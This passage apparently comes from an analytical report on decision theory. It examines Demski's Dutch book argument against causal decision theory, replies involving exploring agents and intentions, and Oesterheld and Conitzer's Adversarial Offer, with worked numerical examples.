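Let d be $1,000. The agent buys the bet for $2,000. During the choice, CDT holds the chance of the million at 1%, even on the supposition that the agent one-boxes. The bet would then pay $990,000 if the closed box is full and cost the agent $10,000 if it is empty:

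0.01 × 990,000 − 0.99 × 10,000 = 0

So CDT favours selling for $1,000, and an agent that sells whichever act it does will lose $1,000.

The bookmaker needs to know only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent also knows. It never has to guess what the agent will do.

### Mennen's objection and Demski's reply

In Mennen's main example, the agent controls only which act gets most of the probability. It buys the bet on a, but it prefers act b and selects "do b and sell". The sale costs it nothing if it does b, and if it does a by accident, it still holds the bet.

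Mennen also considered an agent that still has to do a occasionally but can decide in advance whether to sell the bet when it does. Mennen argued that this agent should keep the bet. The quantity cdt(a) is what to expect if the agent selects a as its intended act, so it is the wrong number for pricing the bet when the agent tries to do b and ends up doing a instead.

Demski replied that the agent avoids the losing trades only because it does not follow CDT, which recommends them. He added that an agent can have different values for cdt(a) and edt(a), but rarely should.

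This reply assumes that CDT advises the exploring agent to sell the bet along with whichever act it does. Mennen's second example directly challenges that assumption, and Demski did not answer it in detail.

### Four ways to describe the sale

CDT's recommendation depends on how the sale is related to the exploration draw. Neither Demski nor Mennen worked through a numerical example, so the calculations below are new. They assume that the agent has bought the bet for $2,000, stays set on two-boxing and can sell the bet for $1,000. The results cover only the two trades, not any money in the boxes.

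| How the sale is related to the draw | CDT's advice | Result of the trades |
|---|---|---|
| The draw can replace the whole plan, including the sale | Intend to two-box and sell | Average gain of $8,890 |
| The agent decides about the sale separately, before the draw | Keep the bet | Average gain of $7,900 |
| The agent decides about the sale after seeing the draw | Keep if one-boxing, sell if two-boxing | Average gain of $8,890 |
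| CDT values each pair of box choice and sale as an intervention, with beliefs from before the draw | Sell with either box choice | Certain loss of $1,000 |

If the draw can replace the whole plan, an agent that explores into one-boxing does not sell. On the other 99% of occasions it two-boxes and sells as planned. Selling costs it nothing on those occasions, because the bet is about to become worthless. The average result is:

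0.99 × (1,000 − 2,000) + 0.01 × (990,000 − 2,000) = 8,890

This is Mennen's main example. It assumes that an accidental one-boxer always keeps the bet, but the agent can do well even if it sometimes sells. If the draw picked the sale half the time, the average gain would still be about $3,900. Demski suggested a variant in which the agent is less likely to choose worse acts by accident. Accidental sales would then be more common if CDT ranks one-boxing with the sale above one-boxing without it. The agent would still gain on average if it kept the bet in more than about a tenth of its accidental one-boxings.

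Now suppose the agent must decide about the sale before the draw, and its decision stands whatever the draw selects. Selling does not change the draw or the prediction. The agent would give up a bet worth $9,900 for $1,000, so CDT advises it to keep the bet.

If the agent sees the draw before deciding whether to sell the bet, then one time in a hundred it learns that it is about to one-box. That means the million is there and the bet will pay $990,000, so it refuses the $1,000. The other 99 times, it learns that the bet is about to become worthless, and it sells. The agent in Mennen's second example plans in advance to do the same thing, so it also gains $8,890 on average.

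The loss appears only if CDT ranks the pairs of acts directly, treating each pair as an intervention and holding the chance of the million at 1%. Leaving out the $2,000 that the agent has already spent, the causal expectations are:

| | Keep the bet | Sell the bet |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $12,000 |

Selling is better by $1,000 in both rows. An agent that follows this ranking sells even when the draw makes it one-box, and so gives up $990,000 for $1,000. Demski's reply depends on this description, which this report calls the joint valuation because the agent values the box choice and the sale together.

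### Why a random draw does not fit the joint valuation

Causal decision theorists can object that the exploring agent never chooses a box and a sale together. It chooses an intention, which the random draw sometimes overrides. A commenter on Demski's revised post made this point about an agent that might have a seizure and press a button unwillingly. The agent buys insurance against pressing the button, and Demski's argument has it sell the insurance as part of deciding not to press. The commenter thought CDT could avoid the problem by treating the decision as the act and the seizure as a random part of the environment.

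Schwarz has argued on other grounds that CDT's advice depends on what an agent controls at one time. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, one of his posts on a book by Arif Ahmed, discusses a case called Newcomb Insurance. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. The four possible plans pay:

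| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that has already made its choice should bet that the prediction was accurate. But each plan that includes this bet pays less in both columns than some plan that includes the opposite bet, so someone choosing a whole plan would have reason to avoid the bet. Schwarz thinks both pieces of advice can be right, because they are for agents with different powers. An agent in the middle of the sequence cannot change its earlier choice, so it is irrelevant that a different pair of choices would have paid more.

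By the same reasoning, the joint valuation is right for an agent that controls the box choice and the sale at once. The exploring agent controls its intention and perhaps the sale, but the random draw can determine the box choice that goes with the sale.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz also distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from performing it. Replying to a comment there, he says that an agent who tosses a coin to decide what to do could not have foreseen the result or the act that follows from it. The result is therefore new information, and an exploring agent that has seen its draw should use it to decide whether to sell. An agent that has not seen its draw should allow for both possible results. The joint valuation instead combines the assumption that the agent one-boxes with the beliefs of an agent that will probably two-box.

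The joint valuation therefore includes combinations that the exploring agent knows cannot occur. With a predictor that foresees the draw, the agent never one-boxes and finds the closed box empty, yet the $10,000 it would owe in that case is what reduces the value of the bet to zero. A bet on two-boxing makes this more obvious. For this agent, cdt(two-box) is $11,000 and edt(two-box) is $1,000. Demski's recipe produces a bet that pays $10,000 if the agent takes both boxes and the closed one is empty, and costs it $990,000 if it takes both and the closed one is full:

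value beforehand: 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900

joint valuation under two-boxing: 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 990,000 = 0

Under the joint valuation, the agent would sell for $1,000 a bet that it is 99% sure will pay $10,000. The only reason to sell is a possible debt of $990,000, which the agent knows it will never owe, because the million is there only when the draw makes the agent one-box. Mennen discussed bets on acts the agent does not prefer, but the agent avoids a loss here too. CDT, applied to the agent's intentions, advises it to two-box and keep the bet, for an average gain of $7,900.

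*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) similarly suggests, about a different Dutch book based on a puzzle about memory loss, that CDT fails because it lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. Causal decision theorists often want to consider such outcomes. For example, the usual case for two-boxing against a perfect predictor depends on what would have happened if the agent had done otherwise. But they can say that this is appropriate when the agent could have done otherwise by choosing to, and that the exploring agent has no available choice that overrides both its intention and the draw.

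Demski could answer that the usual formula, cdt(a) = E(U | do(a)), ranks acts, and that a theory of rational choice should not switch to ranking intentions when ranking acts gives an embarrassing result. That demand for consistency is fair, but there is a reason for the switch that also applies outside this example. Decision theory is supposed to guide choices, and an agent cannot follow advice to ensure that it one-boxes and sells if a random draw may decide otherwise. In this example at least, Demski has not shown that CDT recommends the losing trades to an exploring agent.

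### Uncertainty from limited self-knowledge

Demski's argument is stronger for an agent that is uncertain only because it has not yet worked out its choice. For example, a program with no exploration draw might be 99% sure that it will two-box. A predictor with a faster computer has already run the program to the end and filled the boxes accordingly. The probabilities and the prices of the bet are the same as before.

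This program chooses its box and its sale together. If it selects "one-box and sell", it does both. Each pair is therefore a real option, and CDT ordinarily values options by holding fixed whatever they don't cause. If the program is still 99% sure of two-boxing when it chooses, CDT favours selling whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. The program then loses $1,000 for certain, so valuing the pairs jointly gives Demski the result he wants.

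The betting argument requires a predictor that knows more about the coming choice than the agent does. Demski points out that if the predictor knows only as much as the agent, the agent's knowledge screens off the prediction. The agent's act then gives no further evidence about the boxes, so there is no gap to exploit.

A defender of CDT can still question whether the program's beliefs should stay the same until it chooses. Schwarz raises this issue about Psycho Insurance, a sequence of choices that Ahmed presents as a diachronic Dutch book. Pressing a button costs an agent $1 if a predictor foresaw that she would press it, and wins her $1 if the predictor foresaw that she would not. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was accurate, to win 50 cents or lose $1.50. If she presses and then bets, she loses 50 cents either way:

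accurate prediction: −1 + 0.50 = −0.50

inaccurate prediction: 1 − 1.50 = −0.50

Ahmed argues that CDT tells her to press if she thinks the predictor more likely than not predicted that she would. Schwarz replies that she might begin with a probability of 0.7 for that prediction but should not end with it. As she becomes convinced that she will not press, she also becomes convinced that the predictor predicted she would not. On his preferred version of CDT, she does not press, bets on the prediction and expects to win 50 cents.

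The program in Newcomb's problem might likewise become surer of its choice as it calculates. If it concludes that it will two-box, it would still lose $1,000, because it would then sell a worthless bet at half price. But the loss would be easier to excuse. Someone who pays for a 1% chance that an unfinished sum will come out even, and then finds that it is odd, has lost money without being irrational. Demski can blame CDT only if CDT recommends the sale even when the program is about to one-box, and CDT does so only if the program has not yet learned what it will choose.

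Mennen described a case in which the agent does learn. When offered the bet, it is uncertain what it will do, but it has the information that settles this by the time it chooses. If the bet uses the earlier value of cdt(a), the bet's value under CDT may have changed by the time of the choice. For example, an agent that had become sure it would one-box would expect the bet to pay $990,000 and keep it. If the bet instead uses the value of cdt(a) at the time of the choice, it can be worth something only if the agent does an act that it then considers inferior. The agent knows it won't do that, so it never buys the bet.

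Demski's argument therefore applies to an agent that is still unsure what it will do just before it chooses and that learns nothing between the two trades. He considers this realistic because agents with limited self-knowledge rarely know in advance which act they will rank highest.

His own 2019 example may not qualify. Schwarz holds that when no act is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, a rational agent stays undecided. Some process below the level of deliberation may eventually make her act, but she doesn't choose that act. On this view her indecision resembles an exploration draw, and a defender of CDT can extend the defence for exploring agents to her. A causal decision theorist who thinks she does choose her city cannot make this reply.

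### Whether the bets change the act

The derivation assumes that buying the bet leaves the probability of action a unchanged. A commenter on the revised post doubted this. A bet on a may make that action more attractive, which changes its probability and perhaps the agent's willingness to sell. The argument might then limit how far cdt(a) and edt(a) can differ without showing that they must be equal.

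The bet on one-boxing shows that the concern is justified. Suppose the agent bought it and then became confident that it would one-box. It would expect to find the million and collect on the bet:

one-box and keep the bet: 1,000,000 + 990,000 = 1,990,000

two-box and sell the bet: 1,001,000 + 1,000 = 1,002,000

One-boxing would now be ratifiable, though it never is without the bet. An agent that noticed this could settle on one-boxing. The calculation of the bet's value would then no longer hold, and the agent would no longer be certain to lose.

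Demski's remedy is to make the bet smaller, for instance by multiplying its payout by 0.001. It is then worth $9.90, and the bookmaker can sell it for $2 and buy it back for $1. An agent that was confident of one-boxing would compare:

one-box and keep the bet: 1,000,000 + 990 = 1,000,990

two-box and sell the bet: 1,001,000 + 1 = 1,001,001

Two-boxing is ahead again, by $11. The program that cannot foresee its own choice now loses $1, and the exploring agent's gains also shrink by a factor of a thousand. Demski concedes that a small bet does not help if two acts are exactly tied, and that the reply is not completely convincing.

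He also points out that Dutch book arguments routinely ignore such effects. For example, nobody objects to a bet on an election on the grounds that the bettor can vote in it. If the bet is unconnected with the agent's choice in at least one possible situation, CDT gives bad advice in that situation. Someone who accepts Dutch book arguments in general would need a sensible rule that excludes this one.

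To support this, Demski borrowed from other philosophers the image of an imp that sits on the agent's shoulder and forms beliefs about what the agent will do, without influencing it. The usual Dutch books apply to the imp's beliefs, and Demski asked why the agent's beliefs about the same acts should be exempt. The commenter answered that the imp never has to act, so it never reaches the stage at which the agent sells. Demski agreed and said he meant the imp only as an aid to intuition.

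### Choosing, believing and changing one's mind

Another commenter saw CDT as a rule for choosing acts, with no bearing on what an agent should believe. An agent in Newcomb's problem can be certain that one-boxers find the million and still choose as if its act made no difference. On this view, it is misleading to say that the agent's beliefs about the bet change during the choice.

As the same commenter recognised, Demski's argument doesn't require the agent to use modified beliefs when it decides, although he sometimes describes it that way. The argument presents the agent with two decisions in sequence, and CDT has to evaluate the options in each. The objection matters more to what those options are. If the sale is a separate decision, the agent's ordinary beliefs give its value, and CDT advises keeping the bet. The causal valuation of zero applies only if selling is part of the same option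 as taking a box.

A defender might instead say that the agent has good reason to change its mind. When it considers one-boxing, it supposes that it will one-box, and this gives it information it lacked when it bought the bet. Demski replies that considering an act is different from learning that one will do it. The agent makes no observation between the trades. Even if it did learn something, it would be irrational to buy a bet it was sure to resell at a loss whatever it learned. A shopper may reasonably buy a coat and return it for a fee if it doesn't fit, but she should not buy a coat she is certain to return.

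This reply succeeds if the agent sells in every case. But an exploring agent that waits for its draw sells only when it learns from the draw that the bet will be worthless.

### Agents that know what they will do

If the agent already knows its act, every other act has probability zero and the bookmaker cannot sell the agent a bet on any of them. The agent can still give its actual act a value, but cdt(a) and edt(a) are then equal, because supposing an act that is already certain should change nothing. Demski accepts that his argument does not apply to such an agent.

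He thinks this defence creates a problem for CDT. In Death in Damascus, if the traveller is certain she will choose one city, CDT tells her to choose the other. A defender who says that CDT's followers always know what they will do has to explain what a follower could know about her choice in this case. Demski also points out that the agent need not follow CDT, so it can be uncertain what it will do even if CDT's recommendation is easy to calculate.

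*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent who knows its own behaviour divides by zero when it tries to calculate edt(a) for an act it knows it won't do. Demski considers filling in the missing value by some other method and reversing the trades, so that the bookmaker first pays the agent to accept a bet and later charges it to cancel the bet.

Suppose an agent is certain that it will two-box and that the closed box is empty, so cdt(one-box) is 0. Let the filled-in value of edt(one-box) be $1,000,000. The bookmaker pays the agent $1 to accept a bet that pays U − $500,000 if it one-boxes. The agent accepts because it is sure that it won't one-box. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to cancel the bet for $2. According to CDT, the bet would lose $500,000 if the agent were to one-box, so the agent prefers one-boxing and cancelling to one-boxing and keeping the bet. But it prefers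 two-boxing and keeping the bet to either of these, so it two-boxes, the bet lapses, and the bookmaker loses $1.

There is no Dutch book, but Demski considers it "moderately damning" that CDT, choosing between two ways of one-boxing, prefers the one that includes a sure loss of $1 on the trades. A defender can answer that this result depends on the value supplied for edt(a). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that the main trouble with conditioning on an act is that it can bring in irrelevant correlations, even when the conditional probability is defined. In its example, an agent will do the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on doing that act, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Supplying a value for edt(a) therefore does not show that cdt(a) should match it.

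An act with a very small positive probability allows a Dutch book, at least for an agent to which the joint valuation applies, but the stakes are low. The agent will pay at most P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| for the bet. If it gave one-boxing a probability of one in a million, it would pay about $1, and the bookmaker could make a sure profit of at most about 50 cents.

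## Choose the standard of failure: certain loss or expected loss

Demski designed his bet to cost an agent money whatever happens, but the exploring agent profits from it on average if CDT treats intentions as the options. This alone doesn't vindicate CDT's advice, because an agent can do badly without being certain to lose. Someone who pays $1 a day for lottery tickets worth 50 cents on average is not the victim of a Dutch book, since any ticket might win, but still loses money on average. The case against CDT's advice to exploring agents may therefore depend on whether critics have to show a certain loss or only an expected one.

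### What a losing recommendation proves

A Dutch book usually counts as a sign of irrationality because it exposes inconsistent judgements, as with the two weather tickets. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a further reason to look for a certain loss in this dispute. CDT and EDT disagree about what an agent should expect, so an expected loss by one formula may be a gain by the other, but a loss that occurs in every case is a loss by both. They add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected value are Dutch books. Since CDT is a version of expected value maximisation, it would be odd for its defenders to accept Dutch books as arguments for maximising expected value but reject them as arguments against CDT.

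Earning less than other agents is much weaker evidence against a decision theory than losing money voluntarily. Two-boxers leave Newcomb's problem poorer than one-boxers, but they still leave with $1,000. And for any theory, someone can invent a problem that rewards people for following a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for voluntary losses, where an agent loses money it could have kept by declining to play. These losses also matter more in practice. A two-boxer may never face Newcomb's problem, because nobody profits from offering it, but anyone who can profit from CDT's followers has a reason to seek them out.

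Losses spread over several choices are more controversial. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would do better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT violates. In reply, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* compares an agent's later choices to another person's. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners would both do better if neither betrayed the other than if both did, but neither can bring this about alone, and each does better by betraying whatever the other does.

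Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, applies this comparison to a case he calls Ahmed's Insurance. An agent can take an opaque box, or take the box and an extra $10. The box contains $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would take it alone, and a $50 debt if it predicted that she would take both. Before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

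| | Box contains $50 | Box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Box only, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Box only, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Box and $10, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Box and $10, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Whatever she takes, she will then be confident that the predictor was right, and bet accordingly. Suppose she initially thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely. Given the bet she knows she will make, CDT values taking the box alone at −$25 and taking both at −$15. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, although the second row of the table would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

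Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. According to CDT, the agent's earlier self does better by taking both, whichever bet her later self makes, and her later self does better by betting "right", whichever choice her earlier self made. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow likewise defends followers of CDT who lose money this way as victims of a tragedy of the commons among their selves at different times.

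Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, concludes instead that CDT is wrong. Under CDT, what an act is evidence of is irrelevant while the agent is choosing whether to do it, but relevant to her next choice once she has done it. This difference can lead to a guaranteed loss over a sequence of choices. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, in which connections visible to any observer are invisible or irrelevant.

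Critics who rely on a sequence of choices therefore have to show which choice was the mistake. If an agent loses money through a single choice, there is no other choice to blame.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer involves a single choice. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

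If the buyer takes a box, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. His expected result is:

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing. For CDT, let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1 and B2, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. His choice cannot affect what she did yesterday, so he uses the same probabilities whichever option he considers:

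P(money in B1) = p0 + p2

P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

These add up to 1 + p0, because p0 + p1 + p2 = 1. At least one of them must therefore be one half or more, and the causal expectation of buying that box is at least:

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

For example, suppose p0 is 0.2, p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.3. Under CDT, buying B1 is worth $0.50 and buying B2 is worth $1.10, so the buyer chooses B2. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

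A causal decision theorist might object that −$0.25 is an evidential expectation, so the argument assumes its conclusion. But we can also count the money. If 1,000 buyers follow CDT's advice, they pay $1,000 and can expect to find $3 in about 250 of the boxes, so together they lose about $250.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer give the familiar reply that it is unfair to compare her winnings with a one-boxer's, because they had different opportunities. Opportunities differ here too. Someone who declines has probably turned down two full boxes, since the seller expected him to decline, while someone who buys was probably choosing between a full box and an empty one. But both could have kept their dollar. Different opportunities can explain why one person gains less than another, but not why the buyer spent his dollar on a box that is usually empty.

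### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

If he follows CDT, he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. That purchase is not one of Monday's options, so on Monday he predicts its result as an observer would and expects to lose $0.25. CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20. He is then certain to lose money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

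One might object that this is not a real Dutch book, because the seller knows more than the buyer. The seller would not have this advantage if a third person made the prediction, filled the boxes and handed them to her without telling her what was inside.

The payment on Monday is hard to criticise in itself, because a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. If anything is wrong, it is the purchase that he is paying to prevent.

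The comparison with two prisoners does not fit this case well. Suppose the buyer thinks each box has an even chance of containing money. On both days, CDT assigns a value of $0.50 to refusing to pay and then buying a box, $0 to refusing both offers, and −$0.20 to paying. His Monday and Tuesday selves agree that paying is the worst of these plans, yet he pays. Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of perspective, whereas in Newcomb's problem CDT's advice changes only when the agent loses its influence over the prediction.

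Spencer argues similarly about the Frustrater, a case he devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a reliable predictor predicted she would take a particular box, the $100 is in the other one, and if it predicted she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. The causal expectations of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is always worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the $40 envelope, and agents who follow it nearly always open an empty box.

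Now suppose she can either collect $35 in one room or face the Frustrater in another. An agent who knows that she follows CDT takes the $35, because she expects to get almost nothing in the second room. Spencer considers this a sensible precaution against her own future choice. But a perfectly rational agent never needs such precautions, and would prefer the second room, where she can be sure of $40. He concludes that perfectly rational agents do not follow CDT.

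### Whether these cases are possible and relevant

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies. A defender of CDT could say that the cases are impossible, that they are irrelevant to CDT, or that CDT's advice in them is acceptable. The defender could instead revise CDT or give up two-boxing altogether.

The cases require a seller who can predict a follower of CDT, but she only has to do slightly better than chance. A random guess about which box the buyer will take is right half the time. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the other box instead of $3. CDT still values at least one box at a cent or more above its price, while the buyer loses about a cent on average. People are often at least this predictable. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had won 61% more rounds than it had lost after about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents. If the buyer is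 a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) supports this for Newcomb's problem. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez had argued that none of the proposed real-life cases was a true Newcomb problem, and had challenged others to describe one in full. In response, the paper analyzes in detail how a predictor could become accurate and what a participant should believe about that accuracy. If a Newcomb predictor is feasible, an equally accurate seller seems feasible too.

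A defender could instead say that CDT is not intended for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer liken this to complaining that someone tested a car underwater. They expect few decision theorists to find the reply attractive, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the case that is supposed to show CDT's advantage over its rivals. They add that if CDT does not cover predictable agents, we would still want a theory that does, particularly for computer programs.

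A defender of CDT could not solve this by refusing to advise agents that act at random, because this buyer does exactly what CDT recommends. The defender would have to exclude agents whose choices somebody can predict. But that would exclude agents in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers could no longer say that one-boxing there is irrational.

Perhaps the defender could exclude only predictors who try to make the agent lose, which would keep Newcomb's problem, but this seems arbitrary. The causal formula uses probabilities and payoffs, and the seller's motives affect neither once the boxes are full. If a machine filled them by the same rule without any motive, the buyer would face the same choice. With this exclusion, he would also need another theory whenever he suspected that a predictor was hostile.

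Restricting CDT to ideal agents does not avoid Spencer's argument either, because his principle already applies only to perfectly rational agents. He accepts that an agent who expects to choose badly, for example because a lesion makes her pick one of the worst options, might sensibly take the $35. He directs the argument at agents who know that they always choose as CDT recommends, which excludes agents that explore.

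### Randomising and staying undecided

A buyer with a coin that the seller cannot predict could toss it to choose between the boxes, and would gain at least $0.50 on average. But under CDT, the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box is worth. CDT therefore permits the toss only when the boxes are tied, and then it also permits buying either box outright. A follower of CDT who breaks ties alphabetically would still lose money.

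Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a similar difficulty against CDT. In its story, Death predicts where the agent will go, and the agent can pay to use a randomising device. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT by questioning Death's extraordinary predictive power and the costly device.

A defender of causal decision theory could also require an agent's choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once she is sure she will make it. None of the buyer's three original options passes. If he is sure that he will buy one of the boxes, the other looks better. If he is sure that he will decline, both boxes probably contain money, so buying one looks better. If he has an unpredictable coin, the only ratifiable option is to toss it to choose between B1 and B2, and this makes a profit.

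Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by changing the offer. In one version, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin to decide. She doesn't need to predict how the coin will land. A buyer who is sure that he will toss it expects to find nothing and would rather decline, so no option is ratifiable. In another version, the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Randomising then causes a loss of about $1, so CDT rules it out and recommends buying a box without randomising.

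Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that buying a box is right even in the original offer. He thinks an option has to be best by the beliefs the buyer holds when he chooses it, not by those he held before deliberating. None of the three options meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided, like the traveller in Death in Damascus. If the seller cannot foresee what the buyer will end up doing, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT, who declines and gains nothing.

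If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, even being undecided is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining would still be better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. A buyer who for some reason expected to buy a box should then pay the $0.20. Schwarz is unsure how bad that would be, but he does not think that CDT licenses the losing choices.

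This answers the charge that CDT recommends a loss. But the buyer must still do something, and if CDT gives no verdict, it gives no reason to think that declining is better than buying a box that is probably empty. CDT would then be incomplete as a standard of choice, even if it is not mistaken.

Schwarz finds one of Gallow's cases more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has predicted both choices. The box the predictor expected her to end up with is empty, the next one in the cycle contains $100, and the third contains a bill for $100.

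Suppose she takes A. If the predictor foresaw that she would swap, A contains the bill and B is empty, so she loses $60 by swapping and would lose $100 by keeping A. If the predictor foresaw that she would keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100, so she gains $40 by swapping. CDT therefore recommends swapping, and the same reasoning applies if she takes B. She will probably lose $60, while a follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

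CDT gives definite advice about the swap, so Schwarz cannot say that it gives none. He replies that the setup favours followers of EDT, because the predictor leaves the box empty for someone who will keep it but puts a bill in the same box for someone who will swap it. Gallow instead blames the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves. Schwarz doubts this, because both selves want only to maximise the same total.

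### Revising causal decision theory

On Tuesday, the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing costs $0.20 less than opting out, so he would refuse to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this approach policy-CDT and find it promising, but it makes no difference to the original offer, which has no earlier choice. It can also make trivial decisions important. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one interpretation, policy-CDT recommends one-boxing, because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit to it. Without the peppermint decision, it would recommend two-boxing.

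A different revision allows the buyer to have several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is probably empty. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he buys neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) argues that a risk-averse causal decision theorist can take the Frustrater's envelope. On the theory he uses, an agent gives the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability. If she squares it, and gives the envelope prediction a probability of one half and each box prediction one quarter, she values a box at only $31.25, less than the $40 in the envelope. Those who consider risk aversion irrational can reject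 the intuition that favours the envelope for the same reason.

The same weighting helps less in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3 would value it at:

3 × 0.5² − 1 = −0.25

He would decline, but as he became sure of declining, he would become more confident that the seller had foreseen it and filled both boxes. If her errors are evenly divided between the other two options, his probability of money in each box rises to 0.875, and each box is worth about $1.30 to him even after squaring that probability. Declining is therefore still not ratifiable. Solomon accepts a similar limit in the Frustrater, where an agent who is sufficiently sure that the predictor foresaw the envelope should take a box.

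The remaining reply is to give up two-boxing. EDT declines the Adversarial Offer, but it also has trouble with sequences of choices. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it recommends paying beforehand to commit to one-boxing, but two-boxing once the agent sees the money. In another of Gallow's examples, an evidential decision theorist chooses between two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside them. One box always contains $10 more than the other, but choosing the box with less is evidence that both contain a lot. The evidential decision theorist will give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him from revealing what he sees. Whatever the boxes contain, Oliver ends up $70 worse off than if she had listened to him and taken the box with more money.

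*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support these charges of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. This weakens the case that CDT should be replaced because it loses over several choices, but the loss in the original Adversarial Offer involves only a single choice.

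### A buyer that explores

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer has no random draw that the seller can't predict, so the calculations for an exploring buyer are new. Suppose the seller always predicts the buyer's intention correctly but knows nothing about his exploration draw. The buyer explores with probability ε, in which case the draw selects B1, B2 or buying nothing with equal probability.

If he intends to buy B1, only B2 contains $3. He loses $1 when he does not explore. When he explores, he is equally likely to lose $1, gain $2 or break even:

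(1 − ε) × (−1) + (ε ÷ 3) × (−1 + 2 + 0) = −1 + 4ε/3

He makes a profit on average only if ε is greater than 0.75. With an ε of 0.02, he loses about 97 cents.

If he intends to buy nothing, the seller fills both boxes and he buys one only by accident:

(ε ÷ 3) × (2 + 2 + 0) = 4ε/3

Intending to buy a box is therefore exactly $1 worse at every level of exploration. A causal decision theorist could object to part of this comparison, because when the buyer explores, his intention has no effect on what he does, and he does worse only because the seller put less money in the boxes. But this accounts for only ε of the dollar. If ε is 0.02, he deliberately spends the other 98 cents on an empty box.

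CDT still recommends intending to buy whichever box seems more likely to contain money, because the draw affects all the buyer's intentions equally. Treating intentions as the options removed the loss from Demski's bet, but it does not remove this loss. Exploration also does not make any intention ratifiable unless the buyer explores every time, because if he were sure he intended to buy B1, he would rather intend to buy B2.

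A seller who could also foresee the draw would leave empty whichever box the buyer ended up buying. The buyer would then average −1 + ε/3, which is negative however much he explores.

Exploration also makes certain loss a poor standard. Suppose that on Monday the seller offers the buyer with an ε of 0.02 the chance to opt out for $0.20, and that the buyer explores on this choice too. CDT recommends intending to pay, since he otherwise expects to lose about 97 cents on Tuesday. But 1% of the time, a random draw makes him refuse. In about 1.3% of those cases, another draw on Tuesday makes him buy the full box or buy nothing. He therefore avoids a loss about once in 7,500 times, so his loss is not certain and this is not a Dutch book. On average he still loses about 21 cents, slightly more than an agent who always pays.

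An agent that explores at every choice might avoid a loss by luck, so critics could almost never show that the loss was certain. Expected loss is the better test for such agents, provided they could have avoided it by choosing a different intention.

### Which agents the cases catch

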